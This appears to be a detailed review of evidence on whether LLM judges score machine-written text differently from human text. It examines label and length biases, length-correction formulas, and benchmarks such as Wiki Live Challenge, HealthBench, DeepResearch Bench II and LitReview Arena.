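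GPT-6.1 Sol scored texts an average of 0.09 points lower when a language model was named as the author than when Sergey or nobody was named. Gemini 4 Argon scored them 0.20 points lower, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored them 0.12 points higher. In a second study, Popov used 90 texts written by language models, and all three judges scored them 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under a model's name than under a person's.

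The effect on single texts varied more than these averages show. When Claude was the judge, a rival model's name in the filename raised the score of an article on Welsh junior chess by 0.77 points compared with the neutral filename, but lowered the score of a teaching assignment by 0.11. Four texts by one writer are too few to explain the difference. Popov had to put the filename inside the prompt, and in a small check with Claude, uploading a file instead changed both the scores and the effect of the name.

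Labels therefore cannot explain why judges prefer machine text in blind experiments, which have no labels. When labels are present, they mostly favour the human author. In the second study, Gemini 4 Argon favoured its own company's prose but marked texts down for carrying a model's name. With a neutral filename, it gave its own company's texts 0.55 points more than its general strictness and the other judges' scores would predict. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its own company's texts 0.34 points more, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave its own 0.28 less.

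### Length

Language models tend to write more than people do. Laurito and colleagues had to give their models a word limit because the machine-written abstracts would otherwise have been two to three times as long as the human ones. If judges reward length for its own sake, machine-written text gains an advantage unrelated to its content.

Soumik tested this in two ways. Judges first compared 50 pairs in which one answer was meant to add words but no new facts to the other. On the same kind of scale as before, where 1 means choosing the longer answer every time, Llama 3.3 scored 0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.24. GPT-4o was almost neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter answer at −0.12. Soumik then cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the complete version at least 88% of the time.

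All the judges could recognise useful length, but some also rewarded padding. In 16 of the first test's 50 pairs, however, the "padded" answer was shorter than the original. The scores therefore compare longer answers with shorter ones, and the longer answer was not always the padded one.

Evidence from longer texts is more reassuring about wordiness. In *DSArena* (2026), people and LLM judges compared the same 500 pairs of reports by data-analysis agents, and people chose the wordier report 2.9 percentage points more often than the judges did. The gap was larger for other signs of effort, which the judges favoured more than people did. The judges chose the report with more generated files 71.7% of the time, against 64.9% for people, and the report whose agent had made more tool calls 67.9% of the time, against 60.6%. The study did not control the length of the reports, so the wordier ones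 may also have been better, and it included no human-written reports.

Length can also affect a judge's accuracy without making it favour the longer text. Chen and colleagues found that accuracy generally fell as texts grew longer on three of their six datasets, but not on the other three.

The usual statistical correction, which Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, predicts what the judge would have chosen if both texts had been equally long. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as a logistic regression with three parts. In simplified form,

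log-odds that the judge prefers text A = ability difference + φ × tanh(length difference) + task difficulty

The regression estimates φ, the strength of the length effect, from the judge's past choices. The tanh function levels off, so the first few hundred extra words have more effect than the next few hundred. To correct a result, the evaluator sets the length term to zero. Suppose a judge prefers the machine's article 80% of the time, a log-odds of 1.39. If φ and the scaled length difference are both 1, length contributes 0.76. Removing it leaves 0.63, which corresponds to a preference of 65%.

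This correction suits comparisons between many systems that write at varying lengths, but it is weaker for comparing machines with experts. If the machine's article is about 1,000 words longer in every pair, the regression cannot separate the effect of length from that of quality. The correction can also remove deserved credit, since a longer article may cover more of what the reader needs.

Human ratings help with the second problem. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on LLM ratings, subtracts the human score from the judge's score for each text and tests whether the difference grows with length. A preference for length that humans share therefore doesn't count as bias. In the tutorial's simulated data, length correlated at 0.38 with human scores and 0.56 with the judge's, and the difference grew by 0.23 points for every 9.5 extra words. The judge and humans still agreed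 closely, so checking agreement alone would have missed the bias.

### Could the judges be right?

One objection is that judges choose machine text because it is better. In a published letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, Yu (2025) questioned whether the preference had much to do with recognising AI authorship. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that they had recruited human readers because machines might simply communicate well. They accepted that the preference may be a response to style, but considered it a fault to treat a description's style as evidence about the product.

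Some evidence supports this reply. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters found language models' paraphrases of scientific texts clearer than the originals on average, although they preferred the original in a substantial share of cases. Żatuchin cites work on tasks with checkable answers, where strong judges' preference for their own answers was mostly warranted because those answers were correct.

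An experiment can answer the objection by keeping the content constant, by having people rate the same pairs, or both. The experiments differ a good deal on this:

| Experiment | What changed | Same content? | Did people rate the same pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, summaries | Author | No | No |
| Laurito and colleagues, products | Author | Nearly | Yes, six assistants |
| Laurito and colleagues, films | Author | No | Yes, six assistants |
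| Yu and colleagues, Wikipedia articles | Format and some wording | Mostly | No |
| Soumik, markdown | Format | Yes | Yes, two people on 30 pairs |
| Soumik, padding | Length | Nearly | No |
| Popov, filenames | Author's name | Yes, word for word | Not needed |

Only Popov's design rules out a difference in quality without human ratings, because renaming a file does not change the text in it. When two versions have the same content but different presentation, one may still be easier to read, and human ratings measure how much people value that.

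Those ratings can be wrong, because a research assistant may prefer a fluent abstract that misstates the paper's result or miss a strength that the judge detected. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between judge and assistants shows bias only if the assistants' opinions count as the ground truth. For a specialist article, domain experts should provide the ground truth, but none of the experiments in the table used them as readers.

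The disagreement between people and an automated judge also depends on how researchers measure it. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) had people and an LLM judge rate 100 human and 100 machine short stories on eleven qualities, without saying who wrote them. People's ratings showed a statistically significant difference on two qualities and the judge's on all eleven, always in the machine's favour. Yet the machine's lead on overall creativity was almost the same, at 0.11 points on a five-point scale with people and 0.10 with the judge. The judge's scores clustered so tightly near 5 that even a small difference was significant. The two did disagree on novelty, where the machine led by 0.15 points with people and 0.70 with the judge.

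Automated judges do not always prefer machine text. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), five models judged summaries written by people and by one another, under a procedure meant to reduce bias. The models agreed with human raters that the machine summaries were polished but less informative than the human ones. Scoring informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness separately may have helped, since smooth prose could not then make up for missing facts in the informativeness score.

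## Benchmarks that grade human and machine text on the same scale

Several groups have used automated graders to score whole articles, either grading human writing alongside machine writing or drawing the criteria from it. The choice matters because an article is almost certain to meet criteria taken from itself.

### STORM and its ten editors

*Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced STORM, a system that writes an encyclopedia article given only a topic. STORM simulates conversations between a writer who asks questions and an expert who answers from web pages, then uses these conversations to draft an outline and write each section. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The test covered 100 topics from recent, heavily edited Wikipedia articles of up to 3,000 words.

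Prometheus, a small grading model, gave STORM's articles an average of 4.82 out of 5 for organisation and 4.88 for coverage. However, STORM's articles contained only 14.1% of the named entities (such as people, places and organisations) found in the human articles. The published results include no Prometheus scores for the human articles, so it is unclear whether Prometheus would have ranked STORM above Wikipedia. Shao and colleagues acknowledged that Prometheus might overrate machine text, and the later reformatting experiment with Prometheus-2 showed how much stray markup could lower a human article's score.

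Ten Wikipedia editors, each with more than a year's experience and at least 500 edits, then read 20 pairs of articles. One article in each pair came from STORM and the other from a simpler system that searched the web for its own section headings. Two editors judged each pair, and they preferred STORM in 26 of the 40 judgements. Prometheus had also put STORM ahead, but its scores were far higher than the editors'. On a seven-point scale, the editors gave STORM 4.00, the midpoint, for both organisation and coverage.

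Each editor also compared a STORM article with the real Wikipedia page on the same topic. Editors found the machine articles less informative, though one saw more depth in them. Seven of the ten described the tone as emotional or not neutral, which Shao and colleagues trace to the web pages STORM used. The editors had just reviewed the STORM article, so they knew which text was which. They gave comments instead of scores, so the study has no win rate against Wikipedia. The ratings they gave elsewhere in the study agreed only weakly, with Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa) between 0.22 and 0.39.

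The editors objected to connections in STORM's articles that were not in the sources, a fault that a citation check can easily miss. Suppose an article says that a bridge closed in March and that the mayor resigned in April. Both statements can have sound citations even if the events are unrelated, but a reader who sees them side by side may assume a link. Mistral 7B, a small model, classified 84.8% of STORM's sentences as supported by their citations, yet the editors rated STORM's verifiability at 3.80, about the same as the simpler system's 3.85.

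### Wiki Live Challenge

In *Wiki Live Challenge*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a judge compare machine articles directly with human ones. They chose from Wikipedia articles created between March and December 2025, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. Of these, 304 had earned Good Article status, which an editor grants after reviewing an article against published criteria. Wikipedia has a higher grade, Featured Article, but most pages reach neither. Wang and colleagues ranked the 304 by number of sources and depth of structure and kept 100.

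In December 2025, they collected articles on the same topics from eleven research systems, which had instructions not to consult Wikipedia. The scoring then had three parts:

1. The judge, Gemini-2.5-pro, read the human and machine articles and named a winner on each of 39 criteria from Wikipedia's guidelines. Of these, 21 concern prose and layout, 10 neutrality and 8 breadth. The writing score is the share of criteria that the machine's article won.
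2. A smaller model, Gemini-2.5-flash, split the Wikipedia article into separate facts. For each fact, the program retrieved the ten most relevant statements from the machine's article, and the model decided whether any of them confirmed it. The share confirmed is the factual coverage.
3. The smaller model also compared each cited statement in the machine's article with the web page it cited, which gave the citation support.

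The table shows five of the eleven systems, with all figures in percent. The last column is the share of statements that cited the Wikipedia page the system was supposed to avoid.

| System | Writing criteria won | Neutrality criteria won | Breadth criteria won | Factual coverage | Citation support | Cited the banned page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-pro Deep Research | 58.33 | 46.10 | 67.12 | 28.83 | 66.98 | 23.35 |
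| LangChain agent with GPT-5 | 53.62 | 54.20 | 59.88 | 20.96 | 67.60 | 0.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro Deep Research | 35.18 | 26.10 | 59.88 | 30.76 | 41.68 | 14.74 |
| OpenAI o3 Deep Research | 31.08 | 24.90 | 45.75 | 25.12 | 57.44 | 0.83 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 27.38 | 20.40 | 37.63 | 29.21 | 28.27 | 33.77 |

Two systems scored higher than the Wikipedia article for writing, but no system covered even a third of the article's facts. Wang and colleagues conclude that a significant gap remains between machines and human editors. A reader who saw only the writing scores might think the best systems had already closed it.

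The writing score depends on a judge that may favour machine prose. Any such preference was not overwhelming, since nine of the eleven systems lost to Wikipedia and the weakest won only 2.28% of the criteria. But the two winners had fairly narrow leads, and a small preference had more effect because the judge was not allowed to declare ties. Many of the criteria concern faults that a competent article avoids, such as clichés and euphemisms, and when neither article has the fault, the judge must still pick a winner. For example, two articles might be equally good on 20 of the 39 criteria, with the human article better on 12 and the machine article better on 7. If the judge picks the machine article on 16 of the 20 ties, it wins 23 criteria, or 59%.

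Each criterion also has the same weight, so avoiding clichés counts as much as addressing the main aspects of the topic. Eleven of the 39 criteria cover words and phrases to watch for, including synonyms for "said", and another discourages titles that combine two names, such as "Derry/Londonderry".

Factual coverage has the opposite bias, because the human article defines the list of facts and would therefore score 100%, apart from mistakes by the checking model. Suppose two experts each write an article with 150 facts, and 43 appear in both. Each article then covers 29% of the other, almost exactly Gemini-3-pro's score, and whichever one serves as the reference looks more than three times as complete. The real gap may be larger or smaller than the gap in scores, depending on whether the missing facts matter. In an article on parasitic ants, the systems gave the general definitions but missed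 gene counts and specialist terms. The metric counts every fact equally, so it would take someone like a biologist to judge how serious those omissions were.

This also helps explain how Gemini-3-pro won 67% of the breadth criteria while covering 29% of the facts. Only two of the eight breadth criteria directly measure whether the article covers enough. Others measure whether it has a clear scope, a good summary or no unnecessary detail.

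Citation support tests each article against its own sources, so it could have been a fair way to compare human and machine writers, but Wang and colleagues report it only for the machines. They treat it as a supplementary measure because paywalls and inconsistent citation formats can make a sound statement look unsupported.

### How well the judge and the human text were checked

To validate the writing scores, PhD-level annotators compared ten pairs of articles on all 39 criteria, making 390 judgements. The articles appeared in random order and without citations, so the annotators could hardly judge one criterion, whether the introduction was carefully sourced. Gemini-2.5-pro agreed with them on 83.59% of the judgements, more than the five other judge models tested.

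That figure needs a correction for chance. The judge preferred Wikipedia on 71% of criteria, averaged over the eleven systems. If the ten pairs were typical and the annotators chose Wikipedia equally often, chance alone would produce 59% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.60. Under the same assumptions, a judge that always picked Wikipedia would agree with the annotators on 71% of criteria. The 390 judgements also come from only ten pairs, and a reader's overall impression of an article can influence all 39 answers about it.

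An agreement rate does not show whether the judge's errors favoured the machine or Wikipedia. The judge and annotators disagreed on 64 criteria. If the errors were evenly split, they would cancel out and the writing scores would not change. If all 64 favoured the machine, its scores would be about 16 points too high, and Gemini-3-pro's 58% would fall to 42%. A useful validation would report the errors in each direction separately, especially for the systems that beat Wikipedia.

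Leakage may also have affected the scores. Almost a quarter of Gemini-3-pro's statements cited the Wikipedia article used for comparison. Wang and colleagues removed such statements before calculating coverage, but they describe no similar step for the writing score, so the judge may have credited the system for material taken from that article. The removal is also imperfect, because a system loses credit for facts it could have found elsewhere but keeps credit for facts it took from Wikipedia and attributed to another site.

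Leakage cannot explain all of the results. The GPT-5 agent cited the banned page in only 0.09% of its statements and still won most of the writing criteria, while Perplexity had the highest leakage and lost heavily. The GPT-5 result is therefore the cleaner evidence that a machine can match a Good Article, despite its lower score.

### HealthBench: physicians as contestants

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, grades answers to health questions against criteria that physicians wrote, rather than against a single human text. Physicians' answers can earn or lose points on these criteria just as a model's can. National Law Review's *HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 26 specialties contributed to the project. The answers are much shorter than encyclopedia articles, often only a few paragraphs.

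According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, physicians could improve the answers of models from September 2024 by editing them, but the answers physicians wrote without AI help scored lowest. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring the physicians.

GPT-4.1 was also the grader, so it scored its own answers as well as the doctors'. OpenAI found that its judgements agreed with doctors' about as well as doctors agreed with one another. This supports its use as a grader, but a bias towards machine prose can have little effect on overall agreement if human answers make up only a small part of the sample. Agreement on the criteria also does not establish that doctors would prefer the higher-scoring answer as a whole.

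The criteria can be too vague to catch errors. One criterion is whether the answer briefly describes common causes of muscle weakness in infants. *DeepResearch Bench II* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that a judge without medical knowledge of the topic could pass an answer that lists the wrong causes.

Length is a further problem, because a longer answer has more chances to mention what the rubric asks for. OpenAI added a correction in a later benchmark, HealthBench Professional. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical language model, states that HealthBench scores can be sensitive to length and gives the formula:

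adjusted score = s − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

Here s is the original score, where 1 is full marks. The constant c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult questions from the original benchmark. An answer of 4,000 characters loses 5.9 points out of 100 on HealthBench Professional and 15.7 on HealthBench Hard.

Correcting for length can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench Hard, the medical model KMed-31B has an adjusted score of 25.25, and GPT-5.6-sol has 41.21. Their answers averaged about 4,100 and 1,700 characters, which implies original scores of about 41.7 and 38.9. KMed-31B was therefore ahead before the adjustment and 16 points behind after it. A comparison between concise physicians and a wordy model could be equally sensitive to the penalty, which the 2025 HealthBench results predate.

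A length penalty does not guarantee that short answers score well. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system of several cooperating AI agents, reports an average rubric score of 0.47 for its answers under 2,000 characters and 0.68 for those between 2,000 and 3,000. The short answers had left out points in the rubric. At HealthBench Professional's rate, even an answer of zero length would gain only 0.06, far less than the 0.21 difference between the two groups. The short answers may also have been replies to harder questions, since lengths were not randomly assigned.

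HealthBench Professional also set a higher human standard. According to the summary on Wizwand, a site that lists benchmarks, the physicians who wrote the comparison answers were specialists in the relevant field, with web access and no time limit. OpenAI had selected the tasks partly because they were difficult for its own models, which should have helped the physicians. ChatGPT for Clinicians, running GPT-5.4, still scored significantly higher than they did. This is stronger evidence in the machine's favor than the 2025 comparison, though a language model again graded the answers.

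### Rubrics drawn from human articles

DeepResearch Bench II also uses a rubric, but derives it from expert-written reports. Li and colleagues collected 132 open-access reports from journals, conferences and institutions, which had typically taken experts weeks or months to write. A language model turned each report into a research question and a list of criteria. Annotators corrected the lists, and domain experts spent more than 400 hours reviewing them. The final rubrics contain 9,430 pass-or-fail criteria, about 71 per task.

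These criteria contain the answer, which makes them easier to check than HealthBench's. A report on shrinking towns, for example, would have to state that small cities lose workers because of a mismatch in the structure of jobs, not just give reasons for the loss. On ten reports that people had also graded, Gemini-2.5-Pro marked such criteria with 91.75% accuracy.

In January 2026, the best of eight systems, OpenAI's o3 Deep Research, met 45.40% of the criteria. Li and colleagues took this as a substantial gap between machines and human experts. But the expert's score was largely fixed when the benchmark was built. The language model checked each list of criteria against the report it came from, and had to write a new list if the report met fewer than 90% of the criteria on information or analysis. A second expert's report, like the physician's sentence on scurvy, could fail many of the criteria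 by choosing different facts. The benchmark does not include a second expert's report, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the machines.

Scores have risen since. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, gives these results from September 2026:

| System | Information | Analysis | Presentation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-DeepResearch | 46.42% | 60.69% | 83.13% | 51.35% |
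| Claude's research tool, with Opus 5 | 44.37% | 51.15% | 81.02% | 48.18% |
| ChatGPT's research tool, with GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.97% | 52.26% | 86.98% | 47.16% |

The undated leaderboard on Mercor's *DeepResearch Bench II* page lists a top score of 56.1% on a slightly smaller set of 130 tasks. These figures are not directly comparable with January's. The September results used GPT-5.5 as the judge. When the benchmark's maintainers used it to regrade older reports, o3 Deep Research dropped from 45.40% to 43.00% and Perplexity from 38.58% to 33.65%. The new judge may not be the only cause, because the regrading also ignored images and left out reports available only as PDFs.

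Presentation scores are far higher than information scores in every row, so a reader who judged these reports by their layout would overestimate how much of the expert's material they contained.

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests coverage on a larger scale, though its criteria come from Wikipedia instead of expert reports. A program follows links from a starting article for up to three steps and builds a tree of related subjects. Claude Opus 4.8 then writes a broad research question, plus one criterion for each link in the selected part of the tree. The system being tested is given only the question. The 144 tasks have 44,102 criteria in total, or about 306 each.

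The benchmark scores breadth, which is how many of ten main directions a report covers, and depth, which is how far it follows chains of related facts. Overall coverage is the geometric mean of the two, so strength in one cannot fully offset weakness in the other. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 came first with 57.04%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 50.98%.

Claude Opus 5's score of 57% depends heavily on which model built the test. When another model, Kimi K2.6, rebuilt ten tasks from the same starting subjects, Claude Opus 5's score on them dropped from 56.84% to 40.20%. It stayed in first place, but its lead over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. The score therefore cannot mean that a report contains 57% of what an expert would include.

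DRBench Pro is better supported as a way to rank machines. Three experts rated 72 reports by six systems. Within tasks, the rank correlation between their overall ratings and the benchmark's scores averaged 0.83, compared with 0.60 for a simple count of the criteria met. All 72 reports were machine-written, so the study cannot show where an expert's report would have ranked.

The rubrics of both benchmarks also overlook most errors. In DeepResearch Bench II, a report that meets 36 of 71 criteria scores 51% whether the rest of it is accurate or contains forty false claims. *DEER*, a 2026 benchmark for expert-level reports, responds by calling for claims to be checked across the whole report, and warns that LLM judges may miss errors that only a specialist would recognise.

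Both scores also fail to fall when repetition hides a report's useful points. The *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* concedes that its system prioritizes coverage and that the results can be long, dense or repetitive. As with F1@K, a writer aiming for a high score has good reason to keep adding material. The presentation criteria in DeepResearch Bench II do not solve this problem. Li and colleagues acknowledge that these criteria mainly assess formatting and layout and do not yet consider what a particular reader already knows.

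A rubric drawn from several expert reports would depend less on one author's choices. *RubricAtlas* (2026) looks for analyses that recur across expert reports on subjects of the same type, and can then show which of them a machine-written report omits. This does not establish whether the report's argument is valid. *RubricAtlas* also tested general rules for judging the argument, but they need more validation before they can count towards a score.

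## Studies in which an LLM judge and experts grade the same texts

The most direct test for a ranking reversal, a disagreement between two kinds of grader, is to ask both the same question about the same human and machine texts. If the graders see different texts, their verdicts may differ only because the texts do. None of the benchmarks above does this test on more than a small scale. The STORM study published no Prometheus scores for the human articles, and the annotators in *Wiki Live Challenge* compared only ten pairs.

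A study in which an LLM judge and experts grade the same texts can show where they disagree, but not which of them is right. It needs to report how each graded the human-written text, because otherwise close agreement on the machine-written texts can hide a large error in grading the human-written one.

### How LitReview Arena works

Zhao and colleagues started from more than 3,000 survey papers on AI, published between 2022 and 2025 and each with more than 50 citations. A language model reduced each survey to a short topic, and the systems received a one-line instruction to conduct a literature review on that topic. Four of the nine main systems were agentic, meaning they could search and work in several steps: GPT-5.2 and the Sonar, Qwen and OpenAI Deep Research products. The other five were plain language models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.5, GLM 4.6 and Qwen3-235B.

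The tenth entrant was the set of human drafts. Zhao and colleagues call these expert-written but do not say who wrote them, why, or with how much effort. The topics come from published surveys, so the drafts may be those surveys or parts of them. If so, the machine drafts were compared with peer-reviewed work that took months, on topics defined to match the human text, and a reviewer who knew the survey might have recognised it.

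All 105 reviewers had experience of writing AI papers. They filled in a questionnaire about their research areas, publications and the papers they knew best, and the researchers used it to match them to topics. Each reviewer saw two anonymised drafts side by side in random order, could follow up the citations, and answered five questions:

- **Literature coverage:** which draft cites a more complete set of relevant papers?
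- **Claim support:** which draft backs its key claims more reliably with relevant citations?
- **Paper structure:** which draft sorts earlier work into categories or comparisons that show how approaches relate?
- **Research suggestions:** which draft identifies more important and less obvious gaps?
- **Overall utility:** which draft would a researcher rather start from?

The possible answers were A, B, tie and "both bad", with written reasons. The instructions warned reviewers not to be swayed by fluency, not to treat a high citation count as good coverage and not to accept generic remarks about future work. The study collected about 3,000 judgements, each with five verdicts. (An earlier anonymous version by Zhao and colleagues gives 4,984 votes in its abstract and about 3,000 in its text, without explaining the difference.)

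Asking reviewers five questions about a pair of drafts is more informative than asking one. In one comparison, the reviewer read two drafts about the metrics that researchers use to validate medical image analysis. They preferred the first on four questions, including overall utility, because it covered more and connected the choice of metric to clinical risks. They preferred the second only on structure, because it organized a narrower set of metrics more clearly.

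In another comparison, on the brain's dopamine reward system, the reviewer marked down Claude Opus 4.5's draft for not explaining that the field has no unified account of the circuit. A judge without that knowledge could easily miss the omission in a fluent, well-organised text.

### The experts' ratings and the judge's

The experts rated the human drafts highest on every dimension. The table compares the human drafts with those of GPT-5.2, the highest-rated AI system on every dimension except research suggestions, where Sonar Deep Research was slightly ahead. The win chances come from the standard Elo formula.

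| Dimension | Human drafts, experts | GPT-5.2, experts | Chance that the human draft wins, experts | Human drafts, judge | GPT-5.2, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 1787.4 | 1632.8 | 71% | 378 | 2439 |
| Claim support | 1565.6 | 1536.5 | 54% | 321 | 2470 |
| Paper structure | 1502.5 | 1322.4 | 74% | 317 | 2485 |
| Research suggestions | 1521.5 | 1272.7 | 81% | 407 | 2367 |
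| Overall utility | 1668.8 | 1449.1 | 78% | 310 | 2490 |

GPT-5.2 was close to the human drafts on claim support, which a writer can achieve one sentence at a time. It was much further behind on structure and research suggestions, which require understanding the whole field. Systems' ratings on these two dimensions also correlated most strongly with their overall utility, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96, against 0.90 for coverage.

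Some systems may not have this weakness in structure. In a side study on some of the topics, Zhao and colleagues tested Open Deep Research, one of two systems they describe as designed for literature reviews. Its rating for structure was only 12 points below that of the human drafts, which implies that a human draft would win 52% of the time. Its rating for overall utility was 80 points below, which implies that a human draft would win 61% of the time.

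The raw count of 208 machine wins in 904 decisive matches is firmer evidence than any of these percentages. It pools all the systems, although the paper's abstract attributes it to the strongest. If the nine main systems had been matched against the human drafts equally often, the expected machine win rate based on the experts' ratings would be only about 5%, compared with the observed 23%. So either most of the matches involved the better systems, or the ratings exaggerate the gaps in quality.

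The main LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, then graded a sample of 500 comparisons. On every dimension, its ratings imply that a human draft has less than one chance in 75,000 of beating GPT-5.2. A sample of 500 is too small to measure such odds, which arise because the rating formula multiplies odds. If a judge prefers A to B by 19 to 1 and B to C by 19 to 1, the formula puts A ahead of C by 361 to 1. The ratings can safely be read as showing that the judge strongly favoured GPT-5.2, but not as giving an accurate probability.

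The experts and the LLM judge disagree more clearly about Grok 4, a weaker model. The experts' ratings imply a 99% chance that a human draft would beat one by Grok 4, while the judge's ratings imply a 23% chance. The judge did not favour every model over human writers, since its ratings imply that a human draft would beat one by Gemini 2.5 Pro about 70% of the time.

The judge also seems to have graded all five dimensions on a single overall impression. It ranked the ten entrants in the same order on four dimensions and swapped one pair on the fifth. The experts' rankings varied more between dimensions, with Grok 4 placed fifth for coverage but eighth for structure. The published prompt contains all five questions together, which may have encouraged the judge to grade this way.

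### One misplaced entrant

The overall utility ratings are enough to calculate how much of the disagreement comes from the human drafts, by squaring the difference between each entrant's places in the two rankings. Zhao and colleagues do not publish this calculation.

| Entrant | Experts' rating | Judge's rating | Experts' place | Judge's place | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drafts | 1668.8 | 310 | 1 | 8 | 49 |
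| GPT-5.2 | 1449.1 | 2490 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1285.9 | 2096 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1135.5 | 1068 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Qwen Deep Research | 1117.3 | 1370 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 874.1 | 761 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 836.2 | 923 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Grok 4 | 799.2 | 521 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| GLM 4.6 | 434.3 | 251 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400.2 | 165 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

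The differences add up to 60. Spearman's rank correlation for n entrants is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1))

which gives 1 − 360/990, or 0.64. With the human drafts removed and the nine machines ranked again, the sum drops to 4 and the correlation rises to 1 − 24/720, or 0.97. One entrant therefore accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. The other four dimensions follow the same pattern, with correlations of 0.50 to 0.65 for all ten entrants and 0.78 to 0.98 for the machines alone.

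The two remaining differences between the judge's and the experts' rankings of the machines both favour a Qwen system. The judge ranked Qwen Deep Research above Claude Opus 4.5 and itself above OpenAI Deep Research. The experts ranked both pairs the other way, but by only 18 and 38 points, so the differences could be due to slight self-preference or chance.

Zhao and colleagues report a correlation of 0.467 for overall utility, not 0.64. That figure is possible with ten entrants, but only if the squared rank differences total 88. The appendix does not explain the discrepancy. The researchers may have recalculated the experts' ranking from the 500 sampled comparisons, while the published ratings use all the comparisons.

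The discrepancy affects one of the paper's conclusions, that the judge is better at assessing coverage than at assessing structure or research suggestions. The reported correlations support this (0.552 for coverage, 0.467 for structure and 0.430 for research suggestions), but in the recalculation coverage has the lowest correlation. In individual comparisons, the judge was also less accurate on coverage (58.6%) than on structure (59.8%) or research suggestions (62.0%).

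The human drafts may also explain much of why the judge's accuracy is only 60.6% when it orders the machines so well. Suppose human drafts appeared in 30% of the sampled comparisons and the judge agreed with the experts on a quarter of those. It would then need to agree with them on 76% of the comparisons between machines to reach 60.6% overall.

Other judges did better without any calibration. On overall utility, GPT-5.4's ranking correlated with the experts' at 0.770 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.809. Both judges could still have ranked some machine drafts above the human ones. If a judge orders all nine machines correctly but moves the human drafts from first place to sixth, the correlation is 0.82, higher than either judge's. If it puts the human drafts last, the correlation is still 0.45. Zhao and colleagues report only the correlations for these judges, so it is unclear where the judges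 placed the human drafts. The same uncertainty applies whenever a study reports only one correlation for a judge and human text is a small part of the sample.

### Why agreement between judges proves little

An evaluator without experts might check an LLM judge against a second model. Zhao and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-V3.2, which agreed with Qwen3-235B on 74.7% of overall-utility verdicts. The two models' errors were probably not independent, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

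Suppose every verdict is a choice between two drafts, and both judges match the experts 60.6% of the time, which is Qwen3-235B's accuracy. If their errors were independent, both would be right 37% of the time and both wrong 16% of the time, so they would agree on 52% of verdicts. To agree on 74.7%, they must both be wrong on about 27%, which means that when one judge makes a mistake, the other makes the same one about two times in three.

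The real figures are less tidy because experts could also answer "tie" or "both bad", for which the judge received half credit, and the study gives no separate accuracy for DeepSeek-V3.2. But whatever the exact numbers, two judges that both favor machine prose will agree on some of the same wrong verdicts, and adding more judges with that preference will make the result look more certain without making it more accurate. The experts agreed with one another on 86.1% of overall-utility verdicts, so their disagreement with the judge doesn't just mean that the question has no answer.

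### How far the result extends

The main study covers only AI topics. In a biology pilot of unreported size, the human drafts also ranked first on all five dimensions. They led the average agentic system by 536 points for structure and 485 for research suggestions, but only 130 for claim support. Zhao and colleagues suggest that biology reviews are harder to organise because they combine evidence about molecules, cells, circuits and whole organisms.

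Ratings of the human drafts have been published for only one judge model, Qwen3-235B, so the clearest evidence of a reversal comes from one model and one prompt. The experts' ranking is also based on about 3,000 judgements, while the judge's is based on 500 comparisons. A cleaner test would report how often the experts and the judge each chose the human draft in comparisons that included one.

Newer models have since replaced all the systems in the study, so the experts' preference for human drafts and the size of the judge's error may both be out of date. But a developer who validates a judge only on machine text would still miss this kind of error.

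### Research papers rewritten by a machine

In *PaperOrchestra*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) matched the human and machine texts more closely than in LitReview Arena, where the drafts shared only a topic. They took 200 papers accepted in 2025 by two leading AI conferences, CVPR and ICLR, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro turn each one into a short description of the idea and a log of the experiments. Their system, PaperOrchestra, then wrote a new paper from those notes. Since both papers report the same research, a reviewer can compare the writing without comparing two different discoveries.

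Eleven AI researchers made 180 paired evaluations covering 40 of the papers. Each evaluation compared PaperOrchestra's version with the human-written original or with a paper by one of two simpler systems. On the literature review (the introduction and related-work section), PaperOrchestra won or tied 43% of its comparisons with the original. The researchers also favoured the human papers on overall quality.

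The automated judges scored the same two sections from 0 to 100 across all 200 papers:

| Conference | Judge | Human paper | PaperOrchestra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVPR | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.08 | 78.30 |
| ICLR | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.18 | 76.23 |
| CVPR | GPT-5 | 53.66 | 53.99 |
| ICLR | GPT-5 | 55.53 | 54.15 |

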